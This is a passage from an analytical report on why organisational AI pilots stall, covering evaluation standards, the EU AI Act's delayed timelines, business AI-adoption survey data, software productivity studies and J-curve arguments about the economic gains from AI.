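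NICE's early value assessment is designed for the circular problem that Hughes and colleagues describe, in which services will not adopt a product without evidence, but the product cannot produce that evidence until a service adopts it. NICE used this route for the chest X-ray software. However, a list of research questions does not force a decision unless it also states which answers would be good enough and when somebody will review them.

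The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued its guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It describes how a hospital should organise its oversight but lets each hospital set its own pass mark. That is reasonable for guidance covering everything from scheduling to cancer scans, but two hospitals could follow it and make opposite decisions on the same data.

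NIST, the US standards institute, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have concentrated on how to test. The Singapore pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms in 2025. It focused on whole applications, which matters because a model that does well on a general benchmark can fail on an insurer's old policy documents. An insurer could use such methods in its own pilot, but it would still have to choose a threshold, a deadline and the person who decides.

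### Europe's late technical standards

The EU AI Act shows what can happen when a legal deadline arrives before the standards do. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, among other things, and leaves the detail to technical standards. If a developer follows an officially recognised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

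In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and lending, and a year later to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Developers risked having to comply with the law without an agreed way to show that they had.

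In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements until standards or similar guidance were ready, with a final date after which they would apply regardless. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Fixed dates are better for a company deciding what to do with a pilot, because it can plan around them even if the standards are delayed again. But the delay could still lead a cautious employer to keep its hiring system in pilot until it knows what the standards require. It could also lead a bolder developer to hurry to market, because the Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

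The Act also has a better rule than most for ending trials. Before putting a system for a use such as hiring on the market, a developer can test it in real conditions outside an official sandbox for up to six months. The developer can extend the test once, for another six months, after explaining why to the authorities. The US federal exemption for pilots has no such limit.

### What a standard could cost

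A demanding standard can favour large vendors. If a proper trial costs £1 million, a vendor with 100 hospital customers spends £10,000 per customer, while one with four spends £250,000. But small vendors also suffer most when every hospital wants its own evaluation, as many in the NHS do. Ten separate evaluations at £150,000 each would cost £1.5 million, more than the single trial. A common standard helps small vendors only if hospitals agree to accept one another's results, and this agreement matters more than the number of requirements. Public funding for shared test data would reduce the cost further.

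Standards can also reward paperwork. Srivastava reports that a review of an earlier version of the framework's software found it had approved scaling for a system with no test evidence, because somebody had entered a perfect score as a planning assumption. It had also approved a system whose reviewers had missed all 59 planted cases. The software now gives credit only for observed results. The same rule would improve most checklists. An entry such as "human oversight in place" should count only if somebody has measured how many errors the humans catch.

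The objection that standards go stale is partly right. A list of approved models would be out of date within months, but a saved set of cases and a pass mark can outlast several models. Under Srivastava's framework, safeguard tests more than 180 days old don't count. US device regulators let a company describe software changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, so that it doesn't need a new clearance every time. That works best for small, predictable updates. Replacing the underlying model is harder to describe in advance, and the developer may need to repeat part of the pilot with people.

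For low-risk uses, a heavy standard would do more harm than good. An office that wants to try AI for summarising its own meetings needs only a budget, an end date and perhaps a week of comparing the summaries with notes. NICE's framework requires less of products that pose less risk, and Utah's AI office demands more evidence when a mistake would do greater harm or be harder to undo. The risk rating has to depend on what the system will do, because managers have an incentive to describe their own projects as low-risk, and some US agencies may have done so.

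### Has a standard ever sped up adoption?

There is little evidence that standards speed up adoption. Uganda's mTrac reporting system met the health ministry's conditions and expanded nationwide, but it also had donor funding and was designed around the ministry's own forms. Banks' records could provide better evidence, but nobody has published a comparison of how long banks take to decide with and without written guidance.

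In Utah, a defined route to starting pilots, with published conditions, seems to have attracted applicants. After the Doctronic agreement, four more companies obtained agreements for clinical AI by October 2026: Legion Health and August AI for refills, Nolla for acne and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy. But state rules would otherwise have blocked AI from prescribing, so the companies may have come mainly because Utah was willing to relax its rules at all.

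None of this shows that a standard gets pilots finished. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the AI office stresses that extending it requires a new decision. If Utah publishes each pilot's agreement rates, missed hard stops and harms, and the date and reasons for each decision to extend or stop, other states could use this information to set their own thresholds before starting pilots.

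## How much do stalled pilots slow the spread of AI?

Stalled pilots probably slow the spread of AI only modestly, and mostly inside large organisations that already use it. Most businesses have no AI pilot. Where companies have fully deployed AI, as many have in software development, much of the gain is lost in later steps that still depend on people.

### Three rates

AI's effect on an economy depends on how many organisations start pilots, how many waiting pilots reach production each year, and how much each deployment changes output.

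If 25% of waiting pilots convert each year, organisations will have deployed 58% of them after three years, and 42% (0.75³) will still be waiting. If 50% convert each year, organisations will have deployed 88% (1 − 0.5³) over the same period. In Madrona's survey, the average share converted within twelve months was between a fifth and just under a half, so 25% is realistic and 50% is optimistic.

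But if only 20% of organisations run a pilot, 80% will have no deployment even if every pilot leads to one. The table assumes that all organisations are the same size and that each deployment at first raises an organisation's output by 5%.

| After three years | Organisations with a deployment | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% run pilots, 25% convert a year | 11.6% | 0.58% |
| Conversion doubles to 50% a year | 17.5% | 0.88% |
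| Every pilot converts | 20% | 1.0% |
| Twice as many organisations run pilots | 23.1% | 1.16% |
| Each deployment gains 10% instead of 5% | 11.6% | 1.16% |

Doubling the conversion rate raises the total gain by about half, while doubling either of the other two rates doubles the gain. The advantage of fast conversion also shrinks over time. If organisations deploy 25% of the remaining pilots each year, they will have deployed 94% after ten years, so slow conversion mainly delays the gain.

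This arithmetic leaves out cancellations and the size of organisations. If organisations also cancel 25% of waiting pilots each year, after three years they will have deployed 44%, cancelled 44% and left 12% undecided. Large companies run more pilots, so more of the economy depends on pilots becoming deployments than a count of organisations suggests.

### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys employer businesses every two weeks. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new series rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the healthcare consultancy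 Kent Applied that reproduces the bureau's data.

An executive order then led the bureau to change the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" from 19 October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the survey period ending 1 November, 25.0% of businesses said they used AI. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 13.9% were unsure, more than before the change, though nobody has shown that the new name is the reason. The remaining businesses, roughly six in ten, said they did not use AI.

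Stalled pilots cannot explain most of those six in ten. A company with a stalled pilot is still using the system, so it should answer yes. Stalled pilots would show up as shallow use among the companies that answer yes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of AI-using businesses used it in only one to three functions. But that figure may also include businesses that never ran a pilot, such as a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot.

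In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about a third of the organisations using AI were at the pilot stage. If the same were true of the quarter of American businesses that use AI, about 8% of all American businesses would be piloting it, and only some of those pilots would be stalled. This estimate is rough, because McKinsey's respondents worked for much larger organisations than the typical business.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The working-paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

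If many companies were getting stuck when they tried to adopt AI, fewer should be using it than had planned to. This was the case in 2023, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, a technology news site. The paper compares businesses' expectations with the outcome half a year on. Businesses' forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would rise by more than 25%, but the actual increase was 14%. Their forecasts have since become more accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that use in mid-2025 matched the plans businesses had reported at the start of that year. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the six months to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By October, almost 25% were.

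These totals could hide some stalling, because companies that adopted AI without planning to may offset those that planned to and didn't. The totals also measure only whether a business uses AI at all, so a bank that planned to automate its loan decisions but ended up with a chatbot for its marketing team would still count as having met its plan.

### Why other surveys give much higher figures

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with a measure based on payments made through Ramp, a company that provides business cards and expense software. For Europe, data.europa.eu publishes figures from the EU's statistics office.

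| Who | When | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employer businesses | Late October 2026 | Any use in the previous two weeks | 25.0% |
| EU companies | 2025 | At least one AI technology | 20.0% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data | September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | An executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |

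The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only businesses whose payments it can see, which are probably more comfortable with new software than the average firm. Executives may also know about uses that the person filling in a Census form does not, or may want to appear up to date. The Census Bureau's figures could be biased too, because only about 10% of businesses responded to its detailed AI questions.

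AI use varies widely around the European average. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) puts the share of companies using AI at 42.0% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Companies in both countries can buy the same chatbots, so the available technology explains little of that gap. Stalled pilots are unlikely to explain much of it either, since a Romanian company with a stalled pilot would presumably count as a user.

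### Small gains so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Three-quarters expected their firms to be using AI by then, so if all the gains went to those firms, their average gain would be a little under 2%. With gains that small, turning more pilots into full deployments would not add much to national output.

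These are executives' opinions, from a survey that ended in January 2026, and the models on sale now are much better. National statistics don't rely on opinions, but it is hard to separate AI's effect on productivity from everything else that affects it. The economist Alex Imas at first thought that gains in individual tasks were not yet visible in the national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the statistics were showing signs of a gain from AI.

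### More code, but few more releases

Software development shows what can happen after deployment. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and tracked the change in output for about 30 weeks. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the year of adoption could have been using it privately.

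The developers adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the tools' combined effect at each stage of the work.

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
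| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Stalled pilots cannot explain this gap, because these developers were already using AI tools. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Similarly, LungIMPACT found that faster X-ray reports in hospitals did not lead to faster diagnoses.

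They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output Y depends on the amount of code A and the amount of human review H:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up. Doubling both code and review doubles output.

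The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly overstated. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%. The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes, which were largest for occasional programmers. For the busiest quarter of developers, the three effects add up to about 90%.

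Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. A team that publishes monthly updates may put twice as much into each one without releasing more often. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and AI may help more or less with that software than with the kind studied.

The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common from about mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

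Better AI could remove some of these bottlenecks. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the increase in commits grew sharply after the company released Claude Opus 4.5. The developer data end in December 2025, and newer agents may be able to take over more of the reviewing and testing.

### Slow diffusion where errors are dangerous

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they argue can move only as fast as people and institutions change. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, because tests cannot cover every situation a complex system will meet in use. On this view, a long pilot of a diagnostic system may be a sensible precaution.

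Driverless cars fit this prediction, since Waymo took about a decade to open its service. The Census figures for health care don't necessarily contradict it, because the danger depends more on the task than on the industry. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October, slightly more than the 24.6% of all businesses. But the Census question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters counts the same as one that uses it to read scans. Across the economy, Bonney and colleagues found that businesses used AI most often in sales and marketing, and least often in distribution, production and sourcing.

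The share of businesses using AI rose from 17% to 25% in a year, which is not slow. But this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about AI doing consequential work, because the Census question doesn't measure that. Tracking dangerous and harmless uses separately over several years would provide better evidence.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, emphasise that a new technology needs other investments alongside it. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the classic account. American cities had central power stations by the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

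At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. A pilot that replaced the steam engine with a motor would have shown a small benefit, and moving every such pilot into full deployment would not have produced the modern factory.

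Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that the gains from a technology like AI are hard to see at first because companies adopting it spend heavily on training and new ways of working, and national accounts mostly don't count that spending as investment.

Suppose a company with 100 employees produces £10 million a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and output drops to £9.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the five have created something valuable. The following year all 100 use the new process and produce £10.6 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 12%, but the new process is only 6% better than the old one. On a graph, the dip and later rise form a J.

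The J-curve theory predicts that turning pilots into deployments faster will achieve little unless companies also redesign the surrounding work, and the software study supports this. The theory also fits the executives who had seen no gain but expected one soon, although a technology that never does much would also show no gain in its early years. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing companies that redesigned their work with similar companies that only bought the tools. If the J-curve is right, the first group should do worse for a year or two and then pull ahead.

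### When staff do not wait for a pilot

Other people expect AI to bypass formal pilots. Employees can use a chatbot without asking anyone, and an agent that operates ordinary software takes less work to install than older systems did. If this view is right, surveys of workers should show more AI use than surveys of companies.

Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18% of firms were using AI. Much of this gap comes from firm size. Weighting firms by employment raises their figure to 32% and narrows the gap to 9 percentage points.

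Unofficial use probably exceeds those 9 points, because not everyone at an AI-using firm uses AI. If half of them do, they make up 16% of all workers, which leaves another 25% of all workers using AI at firms that report no use. Some of those firms may have approved the tools without the survey respondent knowing.

The law firm CMS reports that 55% of employees in Britain use AI for work or education, while 35% of companies there have officially adopted it. The employee figure would be lower if it covered only work.

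In Willison's averages, businesses with one to four employees used AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen. One possible reason is that an owner with two employees can start using a tool the same day, without a committee's approval.

But staff can bypass a pilot only for certain kinds of work. A claims adjuster can paste a letter into a chatbot, perhaps breaking the insurer's rules on customer data, but cannot connect the chatbot to the payment system. A radiographer cannot install software on a hospital's scanners. Unofficial use also leaves the organisation without a baseline or a record of errors. Such use can spread AI quickly through writing and research while doing little for the uses that most need a pilot. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

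More capable agents could change this by doing the connecting, checking and redesigning that now hold deployments back. Companies would then turn pilots into deployments faster and gain more from each one. The evidence here predates the current models, so it cannot rule this out.

### Waiting too long or deploying the wrong tool

A stalled pilot does harm when the system works. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI raised the share of cancers caught by 6.7 percentage points. If a screening programme would achieve the same improvement among women who develop 10,000 breast cancers a year, each year of delay means screening misses about 670 cancers it could have caught.

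Deploying a tool that does not help also costs money, and managers may fail to notice that it isn't helping, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. A tool can also speed up one part of the work and cause problems in another. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the lower reliability.

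Suppose 100 companies each have a stalled pilot. If they all deployed their systems, 40 would each gain £1 million a year, and the other 60 would each lose £0.5 million a year through licences, checking and mistakes.

| Policy | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| Leave every pilot undecided | £0 |
| Deploy all 100 | 40 × £1m − 60 × £0.5m = £10 million |
| Deploy the 40 that work and cancel the rest | £40 million |

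Deploying everything is better than leaving everything undecided, but most of the possible gain comes from identifying which systems work. If only 30 of the 100 worked, deploying them all would lose £5 million a year. A government or board that simply demands more deployments could therefore raise adoption figures while lowering output.

The case for deploying sooner is stronger if a bad tool is easy to spot and switch off, as with the retailer's stock system. If each of the 60 companies with a bad system stopped using it after three months, their combined loss would fall from £30 million to £7.5 million, and deploying all 100 systems would gain £32.5 million in the first year. This approach would not work for a system whose mistakes injure people.
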